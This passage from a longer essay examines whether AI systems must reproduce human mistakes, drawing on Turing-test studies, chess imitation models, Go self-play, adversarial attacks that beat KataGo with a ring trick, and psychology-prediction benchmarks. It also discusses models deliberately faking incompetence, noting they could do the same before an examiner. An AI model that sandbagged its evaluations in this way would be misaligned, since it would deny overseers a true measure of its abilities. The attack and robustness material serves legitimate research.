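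Interrogators also judged GPT-4.5, not the real person, to be the human in almost three out of four games, whereas they would choose a perfect copy of a typical person in about half. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a human, which a model can fit better than a real person does. An acted mistake therefore only has to look human to the interrogator. Testing for error consistency, meaning whether the model goes wrong where a real person would, takes many questions with known answers, which a few minutes of small talk don't provide.

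### Acting a mistake and being unable to avoid one

A designer who wants a chatbot to make mistakes can request them in its prompt. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group, used a persona that made occasional spelling errors. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) includes a prompt for an AI that poses as a member of a group chat. The prompt sets a rate of 30% for minor spelling and grammar mistakes and at least 20% for uncertainty or self-correction. Someone who wanted clean prose from the same model could delete those instructions.

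Bergen told UC San Diego that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that takes. They are getting better at working that out too. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), which reports that a language model passed a Turing test in Finland, includes a model-generated role prompt. The prompt instructs the player to hesitate, forget details, answer evasively and shift its views slightly during the chat.

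We can test whether a model is making a mistake on purpose by changing its instructions and seeing whether the mistake persists. Suppose a model playing the imitation game is asked to add 34957 and 70764, and answers 105621. We then tell it that the game is over and we need the correct total for an invoice. If it was acting, it will answer 105721. If it keeps missing the carry on many similar sums, it probably can't do better. The test isn't perfect, because a model that can fake incompetence for an interrogator could also fake it for an examiner.

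Imitating a less skilled person convincingly can take more skill than that person has. To fake a forgotten carry, Turing's machine has to find a column that produces a carry, and by then it has done most of the sum. Turing suggested that a malfunction in such a machine would probably show up as a badly chosen mistake.

Imitated mistakes are somewhat harder to separate from real ones in language models, because a base model can give a wrong answer without first finding the right one. When continuing a conversation between two people who believe a common myth, it may produce the myth because that is the most likely next sentence. It may also repeat the myth when someone asks for the truth. In the first case the model is imitating the speakers, perhaps without having found the correct answer, and in the second it has a real flaw. The wording can be identical in both cases, so we can't tell from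 a Turing test transcript which errors the model would make in another job.

### Jobs that need acted mistakes

A few real jobs call for this kind of acting. Medical schools hire people to play patients so students can practise taking a history. A good simulated patient pretends to forget a medicine or calls chest pain "indigestion", and the student has to ask the right question to find out the truth. An AI in this role would also need the correct history, if only to tell the student afterwards what they missed.

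Practice opponents are similar. A trainee negotiator learns little from a partner who never gives anything away, and a beginner at a game needs an opponent who leaves openings a beginner could find. An AI standing in for survey respondents has a stricter task, because it has to predict how real people would answer and give each wrong answer about as often as the public does.

Such work probably makes up well below 1% of the world's jobs, even counting every professional actor and every role-player in police and military training. Jones and Bergen point to a larger group of jobs, those that include short conversations in which they think models could replace people without anyone noticing. But most of those conversations don't need mistakes. For example, someone who phones a bank may like a friendly, informal manner but still wants to hear the correct account balance.

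These jobs give the necessity claim some support. An AI that does every human job has to play a confused patient convincingly, so it must be able to imitate human error when the work requires it. That doesn't mean the same AI will be confused when it reads a real patient's scan.

### Why any reasoner makes mistakes

An AI could still make unavoidable mistakes that it didn't get from people. Turing argued for something like this before he described the game, in a 1947 lecture to the London Mathematical Society, where he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He was thinking of results such as his proof about whether programs eventually stop. No machine can correctly answer every question of this kind, so it must either leave some unanswered or sometimes be wrong. He said that human mathematicians make blunders when they try out new methods and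 we give them another chance, and he asked for the same fair play for machines.

The theorems concern unusual questions, and they don't make even one payroll error inevitable. Turing's 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* has a more everyday example. As a child, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss is said to have used a shortcut to add a long series of evenly spaced numbers immediately. Turing imagined giving him several such series and then one with a small irregularity. This last series runs 23 + 34 + 45 and so on up to 199, in steps of 11, except that the ninth number is 112 instead of 111. The same habit that makes Gauss fast might lead him to miss the change and answer 1,887, while a slower child who adds the numbers one by one would get the correct answer, 1,888.

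Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths turned this idea into a general method in a 2020 paper, *Resource-Rational Analysis*. They treat human thinking as the best use of limited time and computing power. In simplified form, the best procedure *h* for a given mind is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H}\; \big(\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the result} \mid h] - \text{cost of running } h\big)$$

where *H* is the set of procedures that the mind is able to run. The best procedure will often be a shortcut that is sometimes wrong. People's estimates, for example, tend to stay too close to a number they have just seen. Lieder and Griffiths explain this as starting from that number and adjusting it until further adjustment isn't worth the effort.

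A simple case shows how such errors shrink as thinking gets cheaper. Suppose a reasoner estimates a quantity by averaging *n* independent noisy readings, each with variance σ² and a cost of *c*. If the harm from an error grows with its square, the total loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + cn$$

which is smallest when *n* = σ/√*c*. If readings become 10,000 times cheaper, the reasoner should take 100 times as many, and the typical error falls to a tenth of what it was. It reaches zero only if readings are free.

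The formula applies to machines as well as people, but *H* and the costs are different. A person can hold only a few numbers in mind, while a computer can hold billions, so a shortcut that suits a brain may be pointless for a computer. Griffiths's *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, also from 2020, similarly traces much of what is distinctive about human thought to short lives, small brains and slow communication, limits that machines don't share in the same form. On this account, we should expect machines to make errors, but often different ones from people's.

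Missing information can lead people and machines to the same mistakes without either copying the other. Suppose 100 patients have identical symptoms and test results, but 90 have influenza and 10 have something rarer. If a doctor or a machine must name one illness for each patient, the best choice is influenza every time, so both will be wrong about the same 10 people. They would need a better test to avoid these mistakes, and making the machine less human wouldn't help.

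The physicist David Deutsch gives a different argument for fallibility in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that all knowledge grows through guesswork and criticism, and that no method guarantees that a guess is true. He considers any general intelligence, whatever its hardware, a person in the sense that it can create new explanations. Like people, it would therefore be fallible and able to correct its errors. His argument is most convincing for new theories, where nobody can look up the answer. It gives no reason to expect a machine to make slips such as transposing digits in an invoice.

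A forum post titled *superintelligent ai will make mistakes* applies similar reasoning to AI far beyond human ability. It argues that people and machines learn practical skills largely by failing at them, so an AI that attempts something radically new will sometimes fail, however much it has read. One commenter replied that existing data may hold much unused know-how. Another expected mistakes to disappear almost completely at extreme levels of intelligence, because such an AI could build accurate simulations from limited data and test its plans in them first. That would prevent many real failures where the underlying laws are known. But the same commenter conceded that an AI can't simulate a smarter AI without in effect building it, and even a good simulation takes time and computing power.

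According to the post, such mistakes make superintelligence more dangerous, since it might kill people by accident while trying out very advanced physics. The post also says that people probably would not recognise the errors as errors. If this is right, the most serious mistakes of a very advanced AI would be ones that no human has ever been in a position to make.

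## Chess: programs trained to copy human players

Some chess programs are built to win, while others are trained to play the move a person would. Chess websites keep records of more than a billion games between people, with a rating for each player's skill. Researchers can therefore check whether a program makes mistakes in the same positions as people, and whether it plays the same wrong move.

### Weakening a strong engine

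Programs built to win are called engines. Stockfish, usually ranked as the strongest, searches through possible sequences of moves and scores the resulting positions. In 2020 it scored them with rules that human experts had written. Leela Chess Zero scores positions with a neural network that learned by playing against itself, without human games. Engines have been stronger than any person since about 2005, so websites weaken them to give ordinary players a chance, usually by limiting how far ahead the engines search.

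In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and two colleagues (2020) tested whether a weakened engine plays like a weaker person. They took positions from games on Lichess, a free chess site where the average rating is about 1500, and counted how often each program chose the move the person had made. They sorted the games into nine bands of 100 rating points, from 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out the first five moves by each side, which many players know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock.

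Stockfish matched the human move 33% to 41% of the time. Weakening it did not make it resemble weak players. Even a version that looked only one move ahead matched 1900-rated players more often than 1100-rated ones, and the strongest version was the best at predicting fairly weak players. CSSLab (2020), the Toronto research group behind the project, described the weakened engine as ordinary Stockfish "with a lot of noise mixed in". The best version of Leela reached 46%, but each version matched players of every skill level about equally often. An engine can therefore win as often as a club player but lose its games through quite different mistakes.

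### Training Maia by rating band

The researchers then built Maia, which uses the same type of neural network as Leela but learned from human games. They trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in a single rating band. Training raised the probability that the network gave to the move the person had played, whether it was good or bad. Maia plays the move its network rates most probable, without searching ahead. Adding even a little search lowered its rate of matching human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving it the last six moves by each side raised the rate by about 3 points.

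The table shows the best match rate that some of the programs achieved, and the rating band in which they achieved it.

| Program | Version | Best match rate | Band matched best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Looks 1 move ahead | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish | Looks 15 moves ahead | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela | Strongest tested | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia | Trained on 1100 band | 50.8% | 1200 |
| Maia | Trained on 1500 band | 52.2% | 1700 |
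| Maia | Trained on 1900 band | 52.9% | 1900 |

Maia did worst when the version trained on 1900-rated players predicted the moves of 1100-rated players. It still matched 46% of their moves, about the same share as the best engine matched at any rating tested. Each version did best on players rated near those it was trained on.

Copying people is a poor way to win at chess. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg note that 12 million games of self-play are enough to take Leela from random moves to superhuman strength. After 12 million human games, the Maia trained on the 1100 rating band still played only at the level of an ordinary club player. Lichess lists its rating for slow games as 1582. The comparison is a little unfair because Leela also searches ahead when it plays. But Leela became the stronger player without seeing a human move, which is enough to refute the claim that AI must simulate people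 to do this one task.

### Predictable blunders

CSSLab reports that when a person made a terrible mistake, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact move more than 25% of the time. A position usually offers at least 20 legal moves, so a random guess would be right at most about 5% of the time. If human play were a mixture of good moves and random blunders, with weaker players just blundering more often, no program could have learned to predict the blunders. Predicting the exact move is also a stricter test than error consistency, because the wrong moves themselves have to match.

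The researchers trained separate networks to predict whether a person was about to blunder, meaning to play a move that cuts their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. Half the test positions came before a blunder, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The best network was right 67.7% of the time given only the position, and 71.7% when also given details such as the players' ratings and remaining time.

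They then took positions that had come up in more than ten games and tested whether networks could predict if more than 10% of the people who reached them had blundered. The best network was right 76.9% of the time from the position alone. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because recurring positions come mostly from the beginnings and ends of games. But the pattern fits the idea that some positions mislead many people, while other blunders depend on the player and the day. Maia learned some of people's shared errors, as the inheritance claim predicts for imitation.

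### Better copies since 2020

*Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs, so it can predict what a 1200-rated player would do against an 1800-rated one. On the original test positions, it matched an average of 53.25% of human moves across three skill groups, almost 2 percentage points more than the best single Maia. It was also better at predicting poor moves.

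Its predictions also change more smoothly with skill. The probability it gives to the correct move rises steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with about 1% for the separate networks. Tang and colleagues point out that no program could get near 100% on this test, because a player does not always make the same move in the same position.

The best published match rate is now 57.1%, from Maia-3, which Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chessformer*. They tested it on a different set of games, on which Maia-2 scored 52.0%. They also used the same network design to train a new version of Leela on games that an earlier Leela had played against itself. The new version was rated more than 100 points above Leela's previous network and beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament. Since the same design also produced one of the strongest engines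 in the world, the human mistakes in Maia-3 must come mainly from its training data.

Human chess moves are easier to predict with information beyond the current position. *Otter* (2026) presents a model that also takes account of time and the earlier moves in the game. It matched 55.2% of human moves, while a version given only the position matched 47.6%.

Individual players also have their own habits. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on a single person's games raised its match rate for that person by 4 to 5 points, but this required at least 5,000 of their games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) describes a newer method that needs only about 20. So some errors that look random across a rating band are regular in one person, and a copy of that person will repeat them.

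### Whether a copied beginner knows better

When Maia-2 plays like a beginner, it may lack the knowledge to do better, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. The same question came up about language models that make mistakes in a Turing test, but it is easier to study in chess. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one.

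They first trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect 172 chess concepts in the network's internal activity, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting. When set to a beginner's rating, Maia-2 still represented threats internally but usually chose moves that didn't address them.

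The researchers then retrained only the network's last layer, which turns its internal activity into a choice of move. In the lowest rating band, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. When they trained the new layer only on activity from the highest rating setting, the share in the lowest band was still 80.0%.

These mistakes are therefore closer to an actor's than to a real beginner's, though nothing suggests that Maia-2 makes them deliberately. The result is limited because Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a high setting. They also trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers mostly did badly on the other concepts. Tang and colleagues had also found that Maia-2's overall judgement of which side stands better does weaken at low settings. The original Maia for the 1100 band learned only from players at that level,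 so it may have had much less unused knowledge.

### How a copy can outplay the people it copied

Each of the original Maias plays better than the people it learned from. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain that playing the 1100 version is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

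A small committee shows how this works. Suppose three players each find the best move 60% of the time, independently of one another, and they play whatever at least two of them choose. They find the best move with probability

$$0.6^3 + 3(0.6)^2(0.4) = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648$$

or 64.8% of the time. With 101 such players, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when a program that only imitates can beat everyone it imitates. Suppose *k* players contribute equally to the training data, and player *i* chooses move *y* in position *x* with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. A program that learns the data perfectly will give each move the average of these probabilities:

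$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

If the program then picks its moves at random in these proportions, its expected score *R* is the average of the players' scores, so plain imitation cannot have a higher expected score than the best player in the data.

The result changes if the program favours its most probable moves. Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1 the program uses the probabilities as it learned them, and close to 0 it almost always plays the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues proved that the program beats every player at all sufficiently low temperatures if, and only if,

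$$R(\bar f_{\max}) > \max_i R(f_i)$$

where $\bar f_{\max}$ always plays the most probable move. In other words, the group's favourite move has to be better, on average, than the best player's own choices.

The theorem doesn't guarantee this for any particular group. It is true if each player understands some positions and moves at random in the rest, because the random choices are scattered across many moves while the good choices fall on the same one. It can even be true of a single player who knows the best move but sometimes plays a random one instead, since a copy that leaves out the random moves will beat the original.

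Zhang and colleagues trained language-model-style networks on written records of Lichess games, without showing them a board or telling them the rules. Each network learned only from games between players rated below a set cap, then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks capped at 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of roughly 1500, well above any player in their training data. At a temperature of 1, they did not exceed their caps.

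Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Compared with ordinary sampling, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose, by playing sensibly for a long time and then making one terrible move. If different people make different terrible moves, none of those moves will be the most popular.

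The network capped at 1500 did not rise above its cap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was because its training games were less varied. Players rated 1000 may resemble 1500-rated players who make extra random mistakes, while players rated 1500 don't resemble 2000-rated players in the same way. They found less variety of moves in the 1500 data, though they could measure it only in positions that recur often. The network itself may also have been a limit, since the networks with lower caps levelled off at about the same rating. It was fairly small, played without a board, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

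### Blind spots survive the vote

If the three players on the committee share a blind spot, voting won't correct it, just as it didn't when the emulated accountant's copies voted on the leases. Suppose all the players miss the best move in the same 20% of positions, and in the other 80% each independently finds it 75% of the time. Each player is still right 60% of the time overall, but a committee of 101 such players would be right in at most 80% of positions, compared with 98% when all the errors were independent.

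Real players have such blind spots. In one example position from Anderson and colleagues, the Maias predict that people keep playing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they reach a rating of about 1500. More games from 1100-rated players would only strengthen the 1100 version's prediction of that move. Imitating people and choosing the most probable answer therefore filters out individual errors but keeps shared ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that removing errors in this way is no evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

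Adding a program with a different training history can help even when adding more copies of the same players doesn't. In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025) paired the 1900 version of Maia with a Leela of similar strength. Whenever the two disagreed, a selector chose between their moves. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, Maia alone averaged 0.40 per game against Stockfish, and Leela alone averaged 0.35. Choosing between their moves at random produced an average between those two scores. A selector trained on game outcomes averaged 0.54, although it received only the position as input and not the two suggested moves.

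An ideal selector, which could play out each suggestion against the actual opponent before choosing, reached about 0.80. That figure is partly due to knowing how the opponent will reply, so the trained selector's 0.54 is better evidence of what the pair could achieve in practice. The result still means that the program trained on human games and the program trained on its own games had different weaknesses.

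### Getting past a shared error

Voting is one of several ways a copy can outdo its sources. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*: denoising, selection and generalisation. They tested each by training language models on text from simulated experts about a made-up world, so the models could not already know the facts.

Denoising is the committee effect, in which individual experts' errors cancel out, and it works only if those errors are independent. A model trained on statements from 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, even though each expert knew only 20% of the facts and made scattered errors about the rest. Denoising cannot remove an error that most of the experts share.

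**Selection** can remove some of those errors. It relies on people writing more about what they know. Suppose 90% of the public believes a medical myth, but doctors write most of the text on the subject. The most common statement in the training data will then be the correct one, even though most people are wrong. For two experts *a* and *b*, Abreu and colleagues show that beating both of them in this way requires

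$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x) - r_b(x))\,(g_a(x) - g_b(x))\big] > 0$$

where *r* is how well each expert answers question *x*, and *g* is the probability that a text about *x* comes from that expert. Put simply, whoever is better on a question has to write more about it. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own fields, models came close to perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Something similar could happen in chess, since a player who has studied an opening will reach its positions more often than other players do. But selection fails if the specialists hold the same misconception as everyone else.

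**Generalisation** means combining facts when no single expert knows all of them. If one expert knows who wrote a song and another knows where that person was born, a model might work out the songwriter's birthplace. This was much harder. Models answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts tend to appear together. They answered more than 60% correctly when they could write out the intermediate step.

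Generalisation is the only one of the three that could correct an error everybody makes, because the right answer doesn't have to appear anywhere in the data. Abreu and colleagues didn't test this, because the experts in their generalisation test wrote nothing false. The models had to fill gaps in what the experts knew, but never had to correct a common false belief. To do that, a model would have to give the answer that the separate facts imply instead of one that appears many times in its training data.

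Abreu and colleagues also leave out what they call skill discovery. In chess, a program can discover new skills by trying moves and judging them by the results of its games, since a bad move tends to lose no matter how many people would have played it.

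## Go: programs that learned without human games

The chess programs that copy people repeat the mistakes those people share. Developers of Go programs have instead removed all human games from training. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

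DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved by playing against itself. It beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and China's Ke Jie 3–0 in 2017. Later in 2017, DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and trained without any human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee.

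AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so that score alone doesn't show that human games had held AlphaGo back. DeepMind therefore trained a network of the new design on human games for comparison. This network predicted professionals' moves better than the self-play version did, but the self-play version was beating it within a day of training.

AI therefore does not need to simulate people to play Go or chess well. But self-play depends on exact rules, a definite winner and millions of quick practice games. Few jobs offer all of these, so Go is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could learn, say, social work without human examples.

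### How self-play works

AlphaGo Zero and its successors learn by repeating a cycle:

1. A neural network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible next move, together with an estimate of who will win. At first both are random.
2. The program plays both sides of a game. Before each move it searches ahead, spending most of its effort on moves that look promising, and this search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess.
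3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
5. The improved network plays the next batch of games.

In simplified form, the training in step 4 reduces the quantity

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

where *z* is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), *v* is the network's estimate of it, $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to move *a*, and $p_a$ is the probability the network gave that move. Nothing in the formula refers to a person. If the developers put a human player's move in place of π, the same formula would train an imitator like Maia. People still supply the rules and the design of the network, but a common human misjudgement has no way into the training data.

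Self-play has its own weakness, however, because both sides use the same network. If the network misjudges some kind of position, neither side will aim for such positions to exploit the mistake, so the results of the games rarely correct it. The emulated accountant's copies had the same problem when they checked one another's work. Idealised versions of self-play provably arrive at a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training runs stop far short of that.

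### A blind spot for rings

KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, learned by self-play and became the strongest Go program available to the public. In 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues set out to find its weak spots by training a second network, the attacker, purely to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use that copy's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

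The researchers' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching, and a simple rule against early passes stopped it. The researchers then trained another attacker against the patched program, and this attacker found a more serious flaw.

This attacker starts by placing a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group, and its own stones join up into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save its stones, but for most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring. In one game, the researchers thought that even someone who had played for a few months might have found the saving move.

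KataGo lost to the attacker less often when it searched more, but it still lost most games. Researchers measure search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays better than any human above about 128 visits. The attacker won 97% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million, a setting that takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Wang and colleagues also had KataGo search five positions in which it had gone wrong, using a billion visits for each, and it chose a losing move in all five.

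To check that the ring itself was the problem, the researchers compared pairs of nearly identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring but changed the score by at most one point and left the best move the same. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently. Wu suggested that programs like KataGo have trouble evaluating ring-shaped groups, which are normally very rare.

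The attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and it ranked among beginners during a month of public online play. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. A system that plays far better than people overall can still make basic errors that people wouldn't.

### What people can do with it

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to build the ring without help from a computer during play. He won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available on a popular Go server. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another self-play program, Leela Zero, when they were set to 100,000 visits per move.

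Ordinary play against KataGo is much harder. Pelrine could give KataGo a head start, but even Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed one when he played it in July 2026. He received two stones, worth about 17 points, in each of three games. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin had five hours per game and KataGo 20 seconds per move. He lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4.5 points by playing solidly and protecting his lead. 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that he won the third by 11.5 points. The match suggests that KataGo's lead over the best human, at 20 seconds a move, is less than two stones.

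Other self-play programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. People have since used rings to beat several other leading programs. Another Go program would therefore be of little use for checking KataGo's moves in these positions. An average club player, who would be hopeless against KataGo in a normal game, could point out that the ring was in danger.

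### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired program, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and tried two fixes of their own. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they replaced KataGo's usual network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often a newly trained or retrained attacker beat each version. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the researchers'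 summary.

| Program | Repair | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Some practice games start from rings | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from newer attacks added | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Nine-round version | Repeated attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits |
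| Transformer version | Different type of network | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Different attackers produced these figures, so the rise from 47% to 65% doesn't mean that KataGo got worse. The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, for example, a fresh attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one known attack took little effort, but KataGo still misjudged rings shaped slightly differently from those it had learned to handle. People find both kinds about equally easy to judge. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason.

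Because the transformer failed too, Tseng and colleagues considered self-play a likely remaining cause. A 2025 study, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, complicates that explanation. Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, then had each play the original attacker from positions in which a ring had already formed. The conventional network lost 70% of these games, and the one that mixed in transformer layers lost 24%.

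Neither network had learned from self-play, yet both misjudged rings. Rings are probably too rare in human games for a network to learn about them by predicting moves. People can work out that a ring is in danger even if they have never seen one, but a network doesn't necessarily gain that ability by copying their moves. So even a network that imitates people can make errors that people don't, and keeping human games in KataGo's training might not have prevented this error.

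Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their mixed network, and earlier repairs had also looked good until someone trained one against them. KataGo has since moved to transformers. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* (2026), AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reported much stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Stronger play in general is weak evidence that the ring problem has gone, because KataGo was already far stronger than its attackers when it lost to them.

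KataGo now offers human-like play as an optional extra. The release notes collected in KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) describe a separate model that learned from human games, and a way to combine it with search for very strong play in a somewhat human style. The ring problem was present in KataGo without this added model.

### Does it matter if nobody is attacking?

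One might reply that the ring error is harmless in practice because it takes a deliberate opponent to bring it out. There is a good deal of truth in this. People had used and studied KataGo for years before the attack, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw. A system's average error rate is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,e(x)$$

where *p*(*x*) is how often situation *x* comes up and *e*(*x*) is the chance of an error in it. If *p*(*x*) is tiny, even a certain error hardly affects the average. But an opponent who knows about the error can make *x* come up every time.

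Suppose an AI approves every invoice with a certain odd layout, and that one honest invoice in a million has this layout. A firm that handles 10,000 invoices a month will receive an honest one with this layout about every eight years, but a fraudster who discovers the flaw can send 50 next week. The same applies to tax audits, spam filtering, computer security, financial trading and negotiation, where somebody gains from the worker's mistakes. Human workers can be exploited too, but a trick that fools one auditor may not fool the next, whereas it will probably fool every copy of the same AI.

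In jobs without such opponents, like weather forecasting or translating novels, rarity offers more protection, though not complete protection, because unfamiliar situations can arise without anyone planning them. Wang and colleagues found that an earlier version of KataGo, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed its stones at random. The random moves led to positions unlike those in KataGo's practice games, and it passed too early. A few visits of search or a rule against early passing prevented most of these losses, so this flaw was much easier to repair than the ring problem.

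Some weaknesses also appear in normal games. In a ladder, one player chases a group diagonally across the board, trying to capture it, and even casual players learn to work out how the chase will end. Ju and colleagues collected ladders from human games, half of them ending in escape, and tested whether their networks held enough information to predict the outcome. The conventional network was right 59% of the time and the mixed one 80%. Searching ahead would have helped, but the networks were tested without it. KataGo's designers dealt with ladders more directly, by marking for the network which stones a ladder could capture.

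They could do this because they already knew ladders were a problem, but nobody had marked the rings. An employer can prepare for an AI's known weaknesses in the same way, but has to find the unknown ones first, and in a job with opponents, an opponent may find them sooner. Driverless cars meet strange situations on the road even without an opponent.

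## Language models as predictors of what people do

Language models start from human writing, unlike Go programs, which can learn without human games. But the largest study so far found that post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant, makes models slightly less like people. If useful work depended on simulating people, one might expect post-training to make them more like people.

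### Predicting 25.9 million responses

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Each transcript records one person's whole session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people pressed one key if a word existed in English and another if it didn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejected "seaplane".

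The researchers measured how probable each model considered the response that the person actually gave. A model therefore does well on "seaplane" if it expects the mistake. The score for a response to which the model gave probability *p* is its negative log-likelihood,

$$\text{NLL} = -\ln p$$

and lower scores are better. A model that gave the response a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one that gave it 1% scores 4.6.

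To do well on this measure, a model has to match how people vary as well as their most common answer. Suppose 80% of people answer a question correctly and 20% all choose the same wrong answer. A model that gives the correct answer probability *q* will have an average score of

$$-0.8\ln q - 0.2\ln(1-q)$$

If 80% of people answer a two-choice question correctly, and a model gives the correct answer a probability of *q*, the model's expected log loss in predicting a person's answer is 0.59 nats if *q* is 60%, 0.50 if *q* is 80%, and 0.93 if *q* is 99%. Lower is better, so the model predicts best when *q* equals the share of people who answer correctly. A model that is almost certain of the right answer predicts people worse than one that is only 60% sure of it.

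Binz and colleagues compared base models from three families, Qwen, Llama and Olmo, with post-trained versions of the same models. The base model predicted people's behavior better in almost every comparison. The average drop in accuracy after post-training, as an effect size, was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, which developers train to follow users' requests. It was 0.14 for reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step, and 0.07 for vision models, which also take images.

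### What an effect size of 0.11 means

The effect size here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the individual scores:

$$d = \frac{\text{average NLL after post-training} - \text{average NLL before}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

An effect of 0.11 means the average score got worse by about a ninth of this spread. Psychologists conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small.

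An earlier result from the same group helps convert these effect sizes into probabilities. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model called Centaur on people's choices in experiments. Training lowered the average NLL from 0.58 to 0.44, an effect size of 0.20, which raised the typical probability of the person's actual choice from about 56% to 64%. If scores in Psych-201 were as spread out as in those experiments, a loss with an effect size of 0.11 would lower a typical probability of 60% to about 56%, and one of 0.14 would lower it to about 54%. The conversion is rough because the spread differs between experiments.

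Such a loss is hard to notice in a single response, but it adds up over a long session. At the same rate, the base model would give a particular sequence of 100 responses about 2,000 times the probability that the post-trained model would. Post-trained models still keep most of what base models learned about people, so the result is no reason to assume that an assistant has lost the human errors it learned from its training data.

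### Why overconfidence is only part of the explanation

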